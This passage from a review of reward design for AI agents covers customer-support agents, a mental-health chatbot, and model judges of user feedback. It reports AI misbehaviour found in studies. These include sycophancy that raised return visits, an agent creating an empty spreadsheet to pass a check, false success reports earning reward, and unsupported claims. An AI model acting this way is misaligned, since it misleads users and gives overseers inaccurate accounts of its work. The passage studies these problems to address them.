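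In customer support, a more revealing sign is whether the customer comes back with the problem unsolved. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained an agent that answers questions about a referral programme. They measured how many conversations closed without a human operator, but tracked repeat contacts separately because "closure does not necessarily mean resolution". In a randomised test with about 17,500 conversations in each group, the new agent closed 80.8 percent without an operator, compared with 63.3 percent for the company's older bot. Repeat contact within 48 hours was also lower, at 28.9 percent compared with 34.1 percent, so the extra closures were probably not just customers giving up.

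Neither measure was part of the reward. Instead, the researchers scored the factual claims in each answer. The main part of the reward is

p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

where p is the share of the agent's claims that the records it had looked up support. The other term, c, is the share of the facts in a human operator's reply to the same customer that the agent also gave, adjusted for whether the answer met the customer's need. The researchers counted only operators' facts that they could verify from sources the agent could use, which was about three quarters of them. An answer with no unsupported claims earns at least 0.3, and full marks if it also covers everything the operator said.

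This reward targets false statements that a customer cannot detect, and it doesn't require the customer's opinion. When the researchers rewarded only coverage of the operator's facts, a model judge flagged 76.7 percent of the agent's written answers for unsupported claims or broken rules. The final version, which also penalized breaking support rules, reduced this to 8.6 percent. However, the agent then addressed the customer's need in only 71.5 percent of offline test cases, compared with 80.4 percent for a version trained by imitating a stronger model.

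Customers' behaviour would have been a poor substitute for checking the claims. In a smaller live trial, the imitation-trained agent closed 82.2 percent of conversations without an operator and the reward-trained one 84.4 percent. Yet experts found critical errors in 3.1 percent of the first agent's reviewed conversations and 0.9 percent of the second's. The trial had no agent rewarded on customers' ratings, so it can't show how much better the claim-based reward is.

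A return visit can also be a good sign. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* is about Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose developers treat return visits that way. Choosing replies by the predicted chance of a return raised predicted returns less than half as much as choosing them by a mixture of 26 signals, because it is hard to tell which reply led a user to return days later.

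Choosing replies only to win the user's agreement achieved about 95 percent of the mixture's gain in simulated conversations, but users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. The researchers regard this as sycophancy. A chatbot can bring users back by pleasing them, so an event outside the conversation is not automatically safe from its influence.

### Checking the result itself

When an agent acts on a computer, an automatic check of the result, like τ-bench's, can catch a false report whatever the user believes. But if the check doesn't fully specify the right result, the agent may take shortcuts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that creates an empty spreadsheet to pass a check that only looks for the file. It recommends checking the format, content and meaning of the result. Each of these checks closes some loopholes, but checking the meaning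 usually requires a judgement that a simple program can't make.

Some recent work still bases the main reward on the user's judgment. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a simulated customer scores its satisfaction at the end of the conversation, based on whether the issue was resolved and on its final emotional state. A model also scores every turn against principles such as empathy and compliance with company rules. Those scores can correct an agent's manner, but if the customer cannot see what the agent did, a convincing false report could still earn the main reward, as it did in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues.

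Another approach still lets the user judge, but shows them the result first. Liang and colleagues used simulated outcomes for this purpose, and argue that these work even when the assistant's own model generates them, as long as it does so without using what the assistant told the customer. However, the correction reaches only customers who act on the advice. In the human trial, people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so a customer whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable television would have had no reason to lower their rating.

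Waiting also means fewer ratings. Jackson and colleagues expect this at Cursor as its coding assistant takes on longer tasks, but they think the feedback will be clearer because users will judge a finished result. That depends on whether users can check the result. The programmers who used an assistant to assess whether software complied with health-privacy law mostly agreed with its conclusions, although many were wrong.

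### Asking another model

Language models can read far more conversations than people can, so developers might use one to decide which user feedback to trust. The evidence so far concerns written comments, such as a user pointing out a mistake, not reports of task success.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative comments followed an unsatisfactory answer, so they carry information about answer quality. Training on them improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one, and the paper describes the feedback as noisy.

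Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that much of the fault lies with the model judges that researchers use to evaluate such feedback. They planted errors in good answers, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer, once with a comment explaining the error and once without. A large model fixed 95.6 percent of the errors with the comment and 86.3 percent without it. A small model fixed 77.9 percent with the comment and 42.7 percent without it.

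The researchers next took the cases where only the revision with the comment had fixed the error, and asked a stronger model which answer was better. The judge chose the corrected answer in 54.6 percent of cases for the large model's revisions and 80.9 percent for the small model's. With comments from real conversations, the figures were 34 and 54 percent. The judge could also declare a tie, so it did not necessarily prefer the uncorrected answer in all the other cases.

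The figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors. Another model decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its decisions matched human annotators' well on the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real comments (kappa 0.24). The results on planted errors still show that a judge can overlook a correction that a user asked for.

Model judges also tend to be less accurate where they most need the user's help. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the large model to judge the small model's revisions, it picked the corrected answer in 87.7 percent of cases where it could fix the error without a comment, but in only 72.2 percent of cases where it needed one. If a developer lets such a judge veto users' complaints, it will sometimes discard complaints that contain information it lacked. The model that checked for fixes on planted errors had an easier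 task than this judge, because it was given a description of the error and only had to decide whether the new answer fixed it.
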